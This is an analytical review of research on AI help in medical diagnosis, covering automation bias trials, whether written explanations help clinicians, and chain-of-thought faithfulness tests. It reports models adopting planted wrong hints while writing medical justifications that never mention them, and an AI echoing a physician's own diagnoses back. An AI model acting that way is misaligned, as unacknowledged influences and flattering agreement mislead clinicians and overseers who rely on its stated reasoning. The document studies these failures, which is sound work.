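*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) reports that physicians with access to the flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their diagnostic accuracy was also 14 points lower, at 76% against 90%. These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because three of the six cases in the group with flawed advice came with sound advice. If that group did as well on those three as the other group did, its accuracy on the three cases with planted errors was about 28 points lower.

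Sometimes a little checking would have been enough to expose a planted error. In one case, the patient was a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and cited the result of an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity. The case notes contained no electromyogram. A physician could have caught the error by looking for the test in the notes, which takes the least effort of the three kinds of checking.

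Everyone in the trial took the 20-hour course, so the results cannot show how much it helped, but physicians were still vulnerable to bad advice afterward. They also worked under fairly favorable conditions, with about twelve and a half minutes for each case and no patient waiting.

### Automation bias or just bad information

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that this tendency is a particular risk under time pressure or a heavy workload. It adds that hospitals often introduce AI tools to reduce mental effort, and that clinicians may have to review the output less carefully to get that benefit.

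But the trial cannot separate automation bias from the effect of wrong information itself. To show that physicians trusted the suggestions because they came from a machine, the researchers would have needed another group that got the same wrong suggestions from a colleague or a textbook. Those physicians might have done just as badly. The trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may be due to good advice helping the other physicians.

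The woman with drooping eyelids, however, had an antibody result, visible to the physicians, that pointed to the right diagnosis. Anyone who accepted the ALS diagnosis had to disregard it. That error looks more like too little scrutiny than simple misinformation, although this is one case out of three and the same thing could happen with a confident colleague.

Whether the problem was wrong information or too little scrutiny, the physicians missed too many of the model's mistakes for a hospital to rely on its doctors to catch them. The cause matters more for what the hospital should do next. If the problem is wrong information, the obvious remedy is a model that is wrong less often, which is also the remedy required under the argument for zero-shot reliability. If the problem is too little scrutiny, the hospital could also change how its doctors use the model.

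### Whether an explanation helps the reader

An experiment from 2023, before reasoning models existed, gave an early indication that clinicians might not do better when a model's advice comes with reasons. Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 American clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure, some with predictions from an AI model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians could also see which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used, accuracy still fell by about nine points, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. With the ordinary model and its explanations, accuracy rose by more than four points.

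Written reasoning is arguably more useful to clinicians than a highlighted patch on an X-ray, but AI explanations can still mislead. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested AI explanations in a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The students' confidence did not reliably separate their right answers from their wrong ones.

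One trial of this size could easily have missed a modest benefit from correct explanations, so it doesn't establish that they gave these students none. If they did give none, even rare misleading explanations would make showing explanations harmful on balance. Students are also the readers least able to spot a bad argument. But the result is relevant to qualified doctors who ask about topics outside their own specialty. An emergency doctor with a question about a rare skin disease may be closer to a student than to a dermatologist, although none of these trials measured how close.

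Clinicians may find errors harder to catch as models improve. In the comparison of R1 with Gemini 3 Pro, the researchers classed most of Gemini's errors as clinically reasonable, especially on open-ended questions. R1 made more errors that a reader might notice, such as circular logic or failing to consider a diagnosis. As the error rate $e$ falls, the remaining errors may be the ones that look most like good medicine, so the detection rate $d$ could fall too. Some of those errors may also do less harm, since a reasonable wrong answer is often one that a competent doctor might have given.

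### When the doctor's errors and the model's add up

People who want a doctor to check the model often imagine something like a second reader. If the doctor and the model are each wrong in one case in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only one case in a hundred. In the other cases at least one of them is right, and if they disagree, the doctor knows to look again.

A 2026 review by W. Michael Brode in *JAMA Internal Medicine* disputes this optimistic view. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) summarises the review as arguing that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's accumulate rather than cancel out. The Qazi trial shows that this can happen when a doctor adopts the model's mistake. The doctor can also influence the model.

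Bihorac describes a trial of 70 American physicians, run by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, that gives some evidence that an AI may repeat a physician's own diagnoses back to her. The trial compared asking the AI for its opinion before the physician had given one with asking afterwards. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, an AI that had seen the physician's list of three diagnoses repeated all three in 48% of cases. When the AI went first, the two lists shared all three diagnoses in only 3%. A doctor who tells the model what she suspects and then hears the same diagnoses back learns very little, although it will probably feel like confirmation. A reasoning trace would not warn her, because the model can write a sensible argument for each diagnosis on her list.

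Brode recommends that clinicians form their own assessment before they consult the AI, and asks developers to build that step into their software. The advice is sensible, but the evidence that it improves accuracy is weak. In the Stanford and Microsoft trial, physicians averaged 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another experiment, 48 physicians assessed recordings of heart sounds with an AI that became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy.

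The advice also removes most of the time saving that makes these tools attractive on a busy ward, because the doctor has to work out an answer before asking the model. That is acceptable if the hospital wants the model as a second opinion.

### What happened when radiologists saw the steps

GPT-4o, which Qazi and colleagues used, and the image model in the 2023 experiment don't write reasoning traces like R1's. The closest test of trace review so far is in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), and its main result counts against the argument for ignoring the reasoning.

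The researchers recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and randomly assigned them to four groups. Everyone diagnosed the same 20 cases, each with a brief description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and typed the diagnosis in their own words. The first group worked without AI. The second saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, the third saw a list of five possible diagnoses from GPT-4 with short justifications, and the fourth saw a step-by-step explanation from GPT-4 that led to a single diagnosis. The researchers left the model's mistakes in the output.

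Radiologists who saw the steps were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list of five, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the near-bare answer. The explanations averaged 189 words, which takes less than a minute to read. So the claim that clinicians have no time for written reasoning is too strong for reasoning this short, though it remains plausible for R1's 1,350 words or anything longer.

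Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice do not support their view that the steps helped by letting radiologists judge whether the model was right. When the step-by-step explanation ended in a wrong diagnosis, radiologists adopted it 30.4% of the time. With the near-bare answer, they adopted a wrong diagnosis 25.0% of the time if the accompanying text was sound and 30.6% if it wasn't. With the list of five, the rate was 63% or more, so the steps look good by comparison, but they did not help radiologists reject mistakes any better than the near-bare answer did. This part of the evidence is thin, because the model was wrong in only four of the 20 cases when it wrote out its steps.

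Some of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it wrote out its steps and 75% when it did not, a difference of one case. The group that saw the steps still did better after a statistical adjustment for whether the model was right. Spitzer and colleagues also looked only at cases where the model was either right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with the steps and 89.6% with the near-bare answer, and the steps had no significant effect. They note that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. It is still the fairest test of whether reading the reasoning helps, apart from any improvement in the model's answers.

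The radiologists were much better at rejecting bad advice than the junior clinicians were at finding hallucinations. They declined to follow a wrong diagnosis about 70% of the time, whether or not they saw the steps. The two tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but experience probably explains some of the gap. Specialists seem able to check a model's answer effectively, and in this trial they did so by judging the diagnosis against the scan, which they could do without an explanation.

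The model alone still outscored every group of radiologists, including the group that read its steps. The radiologists rejected some wrong diagnoses, but they also overruled some right ones, and a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one. Accepting every answer from the model, which was right in four cases out of five, would have produced better results on these 20 cases than reviewing them did. But it would also have let through all the model's errors, which a hospital might reasonably refuse to accept even if the total number of errors fell.

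Evidence from other specialists is scarce. According to *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, no earlier randomised study had tested AI help on complex, open-ended cases in kidney medicine. In Spitzer's study, radiologists working on cases from their own subspecialty did 13 points better with the model's reasoning steps than without AI, and about eight points better with an answer that had almost no explanation. The smaller gain just missed statistical significance.

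None of these trials showed clinicians a raw trace. Spitzer and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to explain itself, so its text was written for a reader, and they tested it in a controlled setting with no time limit. A raw trace is several times longer and may digress, repeat itself or change direction halfway through. A trial could settle the matter by giving clinicians the same answers from a reasoning model with the raw trace, a summary or neither, during ordinary shifts. It would also need to test whether clinicians respond to errors in the reasoning itself. Spitzer's radiologists showed little sign of doing so. When the model's diagnosis was right, they followed it in 90.8% of cases if the step-by-step explanation was also right, and in 94.0% if the explanation was wrong.

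## Whether the written reasoning shows what produced the answer

If a reasoning trace recorded how the model reached its answer, it would be strong evidence about whether the answer was right. A doctor who found a bad step could expect the answer to be wrong. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 38% of recent medical AI papers that used chain-of-thought reasoning (16 of 42) treated it as a way to interpret the model. Experiments on medical questions give good reasons to doubt that traces show how the model reached its answer, although some don't fully support the conclusions drawn from them.

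### Plausible reasoning and faithful reasoning

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of an explanation that people often confuse: *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to a reader, and *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Suppose the record of the 80-year-old woman with a creatinine clearance of 28 mL/min also contains a pharmacist's note from last year recommending the reduced dose. The model answers "Yes, use the reduced dose" because of the note, but its trace sets out the Cockcroft–Gault calculation correctly and never mentions the note. That trace is plausible but unfaithful. The doctor will find no fault in it, because every line is true, and will not learn that an out-of-date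 note could have led the model to the same answer. A trace that read "The pharmacist reduced the dose last year, so reduce it again" would be faithful, but most doctors would think it a poor reason.

The reasoning traces used as training data in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* did not produce the answers they reach. To create more than 500,000 of these traces, the researchers gave a model each medical exam question together with the correct answer. Their prompt encouraged the model to explore other options before reaching the conclusion, and they discarded any trace that ended in a different answer. The traces read like a search, but the model had the answer from the start. Other models became more accurate after training on them, but the traces also gave those models examples of how to sound as if they are weighing options.

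Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. People who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, so their ratings can only measure plausibility. An explanation also isn't faithful just because people make better decisions with it. They imagine a system that highlights random words when its output is right and random punctuation when its output is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. By the same argument, radiologists' better performance with GPT-4's steps does not show that the steps were faithful.

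This example also complicates premise 3, the claim that a trace is weak evidence of whether the answer is right. A trace is useful evidence if the traces of wrong answers look different from those of right ones, for whatever reason. That difference can still exist when traces are unfaithful, but it is less dependable, because a model can reach an answer one way and then write a plausible argument for it based on different reasoning.

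Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and expect that nobody will ever find one. They recommend asking how faithful explanations are for different models and tasks.

### Testing a trace by changing something

Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to show whether it produced the answer, so researchers change the question or the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In one of the two 2023 studies that set the pattern for this work, Turpin and colleagues steered a model's answers with cues that never appeared in its explanation, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recounts. One of these cues was the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

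In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the model's written reasoning without changing the question. They cut it short, reworded it, replaced it with dots or inserted a mistake. In one example, the original reasoning multiplied 30% by 24% and reached the right answer, 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% and chose a wrong option, so in that case the answer did depend on the written reasoning.

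The trace changed the model's final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. The model scored 96% on the easiest science questions with or without a trace, while its algebra score rose from 28% to 43% when it wrote one. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on its trace when it can't do the task without one. Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks, which fits this explanation because they can do more without a trace.

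These tests measure whether the trace influences the answer, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. A model may settle on an answer early and still describe its reasons accurately, and a trace that influences the answer may leave out another reason that mattered.

### Three probes of commercial models

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applied tests of this kind to three commercial models: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Each model answered the same 100 MedQA exam questions.

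In the first probe, the model gave up to five reasoning steps, each supported by an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. They counted a step as causal if the answer changed when its quotation was blacked out. Only 10% to 12% of the steps were causal by this measure.

Afolabi and colleagues removed evidence from the question, though they describe this as removing reasoning steps, and exam questions often contain more evidence than the answer requires. One of their questions describes a baby boy with recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and white blood cells that contain large pockets of microbes. Together these suggest Chediak–Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. Blacking out "recurrent bacterial infections" leaves the hair and the blood cells, and the next sentence mentions the infections again.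 A doctor would give the same diagnosis with or without the missing phrase, and that wouldn't show that the doctor had invented reasons. The researchers accept that removing one item at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

Removing steps lowered overall accuracy by 2 points for ChatGPT, 5 for Gemini and 8 for Claude, so the evidence the models quoted did matter to their answers, at least a little. (The paper's text gives 1 point for Claude, but its own rates imply 8.) The paper also reports that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this is misleading because it calculated the two rates over different questions. For ChatGPT, removals corrected 31% of wrong answers and spoiled 5% of right ones. The model had started with only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones, so an average removal corrected two or three answers and spoiled four or five.

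The second probe changed the position of the correct option. The prompt contained three worked examples in which the right answer was always B, to test whether the models would then choose B when it was wrong. They did so in only 1% or 2% of cases. No explanation mentioned the position, but the position had little influence on the answers. The examples may, however, have pushed Gemini away from B, since on the same 100 questions it scored 80% when B was right and 97% when B was wrong.

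In the third probe, the researchers planted a hint, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B". The results are the most troubling of the three:

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted wrong option | Explanation mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

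Claude followed the hint just as often whether or not it mentioned it. In most of the replies that did not mention the hint, it gave the hinted answer and supported it only with a medical argument. On a ward, the hint might be the words "known migraine" in a referral letter. If the model adopts that diagnosis and argues for it from the symptoms, the doctor appears to have two independent opinions but has only one.

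The study's design may partly explain these results. The prompt told the models that the hinted answer was correct, and developers train models to follow what users tell them. The researchers searched for acknowledgements by matching word patterns, so they may have missed subtle ones. They also tested only a justification of two to four sentences in the model's reply. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 can reason before they reply, so a hidden trace may have mentioned the hint, though that would be of little help to a clinician who never sees the trace.

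Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the models' replies to 30 health questions from a Reddit forum, on a scale from 1 to 5. For medical accuracy, the physicians gave ChatGPT 4.03, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. They also rated ChatGPT's replies the most complete and the least likely to cause harm. The lay readers trusted all three about equally, with averages from 3.83 to 3.98. They found Gemini's replies the easiest to understand, although the physicians rated them the least accurate.

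The researchers treat the physicians' ratings as an assessment of faithfulness, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument no reader can assess that. The ratings are more interesting as a measure of plausibility. The models' scores for logical consistency ranged only from 4.02 to 4.10, while their scores for accuracy differed by half a point, so the less accurate replies seemed almost as logical, at least to these five physicians.

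### When "acute" became "chronic"

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, using 14 models and 200 questions from each of four medical question sets. Eleven were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which anyone can download and run. Four of these had extra medical training, and two others had training in written reasoning. The remaining three were the commercial models GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

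The researchers edited both the questions and the traces. In the questions, they changed details a doctor would normally notice. They altered the patient's age or sex, turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or replaced "mild" with "severe". They then checked whether the new trace reflected the change and whether the answer changed.

The *Chain-Decoupling Rate* is the share of edits where the trace does not register the change and the answer does not change. For the 11 open models, which received 10,615 of these edits in total, the rate was 72.9%. The full results were:

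| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trace registered the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Trace did not register the edit | **72.9%** | 16.6% |

One question was which drug is given to prevent acute mountain sickness, the headache and nausea that people can get when they climb too high too fast. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different condition, in which people who have lived at altitude for years make too many red blood cells. In its new written reasoning, the model described mountain sickness as "also known as acute mountain sickness", discussed treatment for the acute form and chose acetazolamide again.

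Xu and colleagues present this as a trace disconnected from the question, which it is, but it may still be faithful to how the model reached its answer. If the model missed the word "chronic", a trace about the acute form accurately records the mistake. A doctor who read it would see that the model had answered a different question. The answer alone would not reveal this, particularly since doctors have also used acetazolamide for the chronic form. A high Chain-Decoupling Rate is worrying because it suggests that models overlook clinical details, but it does not show whether a trace is unfaithful or accurately records a misreading.

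The 16.6% of cases are better evidence of unfaithfulness, because the edit changed the answer but the trace did not mention the new detail. Chance probably does not explain these changes, since the researchers had the open models pick the most likely token every time. Edits changed the answer in 19.5% of all cases, and in about 85% of those the trace did not mention the new detail. One weak model, Meditron-7B, accounts for much of the 16.6%, but the 85% figure is almost the same without it.

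Training on written reasoning did not solve the problem. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output had a Chain-Decoupling Rate of only 50.9%, but in another 35.8% of cases its answer changed and its written reasoning did not show why.

### Why an unchanged answer is hard to interpret

Two board-certified clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. A model could therefore have kept its answer because it considered the change and rightly decided that it made no difference.

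Xu and colleagues reply that a faithful trace should at least mention the change. This is reasonable for "acute" and "chronic" but less so for a patient's age, which may not affect the answer. By the researchers' figures, more than half of the edits behind the 72.9% changed only the patient's age or sex. The two clinicians also judged some of the edited questions invalid, one rejecting 5.6% and the other 26.9%.

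The method of detecting a change is more reliable. The main rule was to search the trace for the new word, which could have missed a trace that took account of the change in different words. So the researchers had a language model judge the traces by their meaning, which gave a rate of 74.3%.

Editing the traces had little effect on accuracy. The edits halved the trace, deleted a step, changed a number, inserted an irrelevant sentence or swapped two steps, and the model then continued from the edited trace. For 11 of the 14 models, average accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points. GPT-4o scored 85% before and after. Asking the open models for a direct answer did not generally lower their accuracy either.

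The traces may still have contributed to the answers, because the question stayed in the prompt and a model that lost half its trace could write the missing half again. Accuracy can also stay stable while many individual answers change. In six of the seven ordinary open models with usable figures, cutting the trace short changed the answer between 11% and 30% of the time. Some of those changes must have been for the better and others for the worse, or accuracy would have changed too.

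The results may not carry over to the models that doctors use. The open models were small, and some were poor at medicine. Meditron-7B got only 24% of the questions right. For the commercial models, the researchers stored the answers but not the traces, so they could not calculate a Chain-Decoupling Rate. Every question was multiple choice, which gives a model less to reason about than a patient's history does.

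Xu and colleagues call a trace "decorative" when it does not drive the answer. They say this is a weaker claim than calling the trace unfaithful, which would mean that it misdescribes what did drive the answer. They add that a decorative trace might still help a reader audit the answer.

### Problems that need written steps

Defenders of traces can argue that these tests mostly used questions that were too easy. A model that can recognise Chediak–Higashi syndrome at once doesn't need a trace, so what it writes will have little effect on its answer. But if a problem is too hard to solve without written steps, the answer must depend partly on those steps, and anyone who reads them is reading part of what produced it.

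METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) is the best support for this reply. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 maths problems that they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while harder ones hid it in a calculation or puzzle that the models could not work out without writing out the steps. Among 21,272 traces with the harder clues, METR found only three that were plausibly unfaithful.

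METR's standard was looser than the one Afolabi and colleagues used. A trace passed if it mentioned the clue or showed every major step from the clue to the answer. In one of METR's illustrations, the trace attributes the numbers to a dream but passes because it shows the arithmetic. This standard is sensible for someone who wants to know what calculation a model performed, but less useful to a doctor who needs to know whether a diagnosis came from the patient's symptoms or from the referral letter. When METR required the trace to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues.

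Unfaithful traces could still reveal that a model had used a clue. OpenAI's o3 read the traces without seeing the clues and detected 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used one, while wrongly flagging 3.8% of the others. Such detection may be easier in mathematics than in medicine. A correct number that appears without a derivation after failed attempts at a hard problem is conspicuous, whereas a few sentences in favour of migraine look much the same whether or not a letter suggested the diagnosis. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because the models otherwise tended not to use them.

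The nearest medical evidence comes from Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*. They asked six models to name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 MedQA questions, then removed each concept from the question. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The share was higher on harder questions. For MiniMax-M2.5, it was 3.5% on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones, and for a version of DeepSeek-R1 it reached 58.2% on hard ones.

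The defender of traces would predict this, but only 23 questions counted as hard. A simpler explanation is that a model unsure of its answer may switch to another option after almost any change to the question, whether or not its stated reasons are the real ones. That would also explain why removing a concept changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of right ones. Bolla and colleagues treat this difference as a warning that right answers can rest on shortcuts. If their score does measure faithfulness, however, the traces behind wrong answers would be the more faithful ones, which would help a doctor who reads traces to find errors.

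Other recent measurements give different results, partly because they measure different things. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a language model to grade whether a person could follow the traces that several frontier models wrote on hard problems, and whether each trace contained all the reasoning needed to reach the same output. The models scored well on both. A clinician wants a complete and readable argument, but a model could also write one for an answer it had reached in another way.

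*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary models when the prompt contained a hint. It also describes a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Claude showed a similar pattern in the medical hint test, where it mentioned about half of the wrong hints and none of the correct ones. This is safer than the reverse, because a doctor most needs to know about a hint when it is wrong.

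Faithfulness varies widely between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an evaluation of 12 open models that scored from 39.7% to 89.9%, in which training method predicted a model's score better than size did. It also cites evidence that rewarding only correct answers during reinforcement learning lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in much this way. A hospital therefore can't assume that a more capable model will write more faithful traces. Outside researchers will also struggle to repeat these tests on the newest GPT and Claude models, because the developers hide the raw traces.

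Premise 3 is therefore more convincing for some clinical questions than for others. The trace is probably weak evidence of how the model reached its answer when the answer depends on recognising a pattern, as with the silver-haired baby. It is more likely to contain the actual working when the answer depends on a chain of calculations, such as adjusting an infusion for weight, kidney function and a second drug. This gives a doctor some reason to read traces selectively. But a doctor cannot easily tell which questions a given model could have answered without writing anything, and METR had to test each model on each clue to find out.

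### Claims that a reader can check

A reader who knows the subject can spot an error in a model's written reasoning whether or not that reasoning produced the answer, as with the missing factor for women. For *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, eleven doctors reviewed a model's reasoning on 75 questions. They found that the model's main weakness was a lack of medical knowledge rather than bad logic. For example, it misapplied standard diagnostic protocols and gave too much weight to isolated details in a patient's history.

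How a doctor should respond to a fault in the written reasoning does depend on whether that reasoning produced the answer. If the faulty step led to the answer, the answer is suspect, but if the written reasoning played no part, the answer may still be right and rejecting it could harm the patient. It is safer to check the claim itself. In the kidney example, that means recalculating the creatinine clearance and choosing the dose from the result, regardless of the model's answer.

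## Whether answers get worse when the model does not reason in writing

A hospital that doubts anyone will read a model's reasoning could ask for direct answers instead, which arrive sooner and cost less to generate. The small open models in Xu and colleagues' study lost little exam accuracy when they answered directly. That result may not hold for patients' notes, which usually don't set out the relevant findings as neatly as exam questions do. The effect of written reasoning also depends on whether the developer trained the model to reason or the user just told it to.

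### Step-by-step prompts on real clinical text

Early tests of chain-of-thought prompting in medicine mostly used exam questions. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024) tested models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on two sets of exam questions and one set of questions about published research abstracts. Wu and colleagues, who cite that work as evidence that the benefit was inconsistent, tested the method on health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Their 87 tasks covered eight types, including choosing a diagnosis from a list, extracting events from a note, assigning codes, answering questions and writing summaries.

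Each of the 95 models did every task with both the answer-only and the step-by-step prompt. The researchers scored only the final answer, and for each model and task they calculated

$$\Delta = S_{\text{steps}} - S_{\text{answer only}}, \qquad \Delta_{\%} = \frac{S_{\text{steps}} - S_{\text{answer only}}}{S_{\text{answer only}}}$$

where $S$ is the score. They then averaged over the tasks. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7, a loss of 3.5 points or 8.0%. DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 points (4.9%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest score of all, lost 1.6 (3.5%). Altogether 82 of the 95 models, or 86.3%, did worse when they wrote out steps. Ten of the 13 that improved gained less than a point.

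The result does not depend on the wording of one pair of prompts. The researchers wrote four more pairs and tested them on four models, and the step-by-step version scored lower every time, by 1.2 to 3.4 points.

The losses grew with the length of the trace. Wu and colleagues sorted each model's traces into ten groups by length and compared the two prompts on the same items within each group. GPT-4o's relative loss rose from roughly 5% for the shortest traces to 15% for the longest, and that of MeLLaMA-70B, a medical model, rose from 5% to 22%. Because the comparison used the same items for both prompts, the pattern can't be explained merely by harder questions producing longer traces. It doesn't prove that length causes the losses, because a model that has already made a mistake may write for longer.

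Wu and colleagues also report that stronger models lose less, but this is true only of relative losses. The fifth of models with the best answer-only scores lost 5.8% on average, and the weakest fifth lost 9.9%. Averaging the scores they publish for each model gives a loss of about 2.4 points in the top fifth, 1.9 in the bottom fifth and 2.5 in the groups in between. A two-point drop is a larger share of a weak model's score of 20 than of a strong model's score of 44. These figures give little reason to expect the loss to disappear as models improve.

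### What an answer-only prompt leaves out

The study compares two prompts, so its results do not show that reasoning makes clinical answers worse, although they are sometimes read that way. DeepSeek-R1 may write a long reasoning trace under both prompts. The step-by-step prompt probably led it to add a second explanation in its reply, after it had already reasoned through the question.

The study's scores allow a better comparison, because Wu and colleagues ran eight models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with built-in reasoning on and then off. Under the same answer-only prompt, all eight scored 1.7 to 6.1 points higher with reasoning on. The 8-billion-parameter model, for example, rose from 33.9 to 40.0. When reasoning was on, also asking for steps in the reply lowered the score of seven of the eight. The best of the four combinations for those seven was reasoning on with the answer-only prompt,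 which is close to the approach recommended in the argument for zero-shot reliability.

The tasks and the scoring limit what the study can show about diagnosis. Most of the tasks involve finding or classifying something already in the text, and finding a drug name, for example, takes little reasoning. The researchers scored question answering and summaries by how many words the output shared with a reference text, so a correct answer in different words could lose marks. Some models often failed to give a valid answer after writing out their steps, so part of the loss may come from answers in the wrong format. Wu and colleagues excluded models with less than 90% valid responses from their analysis of how closely traces kept to the record.

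The study also found evidence of real mistakes. OpenAI's o3 checked reasoning traces from three hard tasks based on hospital records, and a clinician reviewed a sample of its judgments. Claims that o3 judged unsupported or medically false appeared in 7.7% of GPT-4o's traces and 25.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's. One recurring mistake was treating a patient's past condition as current. Performance losses were smaller where traces kept to the medical concepts in the record.

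### Models that developers trained to reason

More recent models benefit more clearly from reasoning. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, compares current models with reasoning switched on and off. In the table, MedXpertQA contains difficult licensing and specialty questions, the JAMA column covers published clinical cases, and HealthBench Professional uses 525 conversations in which physicians tried out a chatbot designed for clinical staff.

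| Model (reasoning off → on) | MedQA | MedXpertQA | JAMA cases | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9 → 96.3 | 60.5 → 62.3 | 87.2 → 88.9 | 67.9 → 69.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.8 → 96.4 | 52.6 → 59.5 | 86.4 → 87.7 | 62.4 → 66.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 84.7 → 95.2 | 30.0 → 51.4 | 76.1 → 83.0 | 41.4 → 46.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.1 → 94.4 | 53.9 → 58.6 | 75.9 → 78.0 | 37.9 → 42.0 |

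The report has data for 36 such comparisons between general-purpose models, counting those from two Qwen models and two further tests. Reasoning raised the score in 35 of them. The exception was GPT-5.6-sol, whose score on the hardest health conversations fell from 38.6 to 36.1 with reasoning.

The gain from reasoning varies widely between models. Out of every 1,000 MedQA questions, Claude Opus 5 would get about 42 wrong with reasoning off and 37 with it on. GPT-5.6-sol would go from 63 wrong answers to 36, and GLM-5.2, a large open model, from 153 to 48. For questions like these, turning reasoning off would add about 5 errors per 1,000 for a hospital using Claude Opus 5, but would roughly triple the errors for one running GLM-5.2 on its own computers. These figures may understate the benefit of reasoning, because a model with its reasoning mode off can still write out steps in its reply.

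Outside researchers can't run the same comparison on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra because the developers don't let users switch reasoning off.

*Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) found similar gains on ordinary medical questions. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 74.9% with no reasoning to 81.3% with a medium amount. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rose from 71.0% to 77.6%, but the model also became easier to mislead. One kind of planted false context misled it 54.0% of the time at the medium setting, up from 37.5%.

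Training a model to reason may also make it depend less on recognising a familiar answer. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them. A model that works out the answer and finds it missing should choose the new option, but one that relies on familiar pairings of question and answer will tend to pick a wrong one.

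DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers out of 68 to 57 (9 percentage points), and OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 65 to 54 (16 points). The four standard models fell by 26 to 38 points. Llama 3.3 70B went from 81% to 43%.

Bedi and colleagues told all six models to write out their steps, so there are no direct answers for comparison and the experiment cannot show what the steps contributed. The four standard models' scores fell despite the step-by-step prompt. The two reasoning models' scores fell less, but these models differ from the other four in more than their reasoning, and with 68 questions the true drop for R1 could be anywhere from 3 to 19 points.

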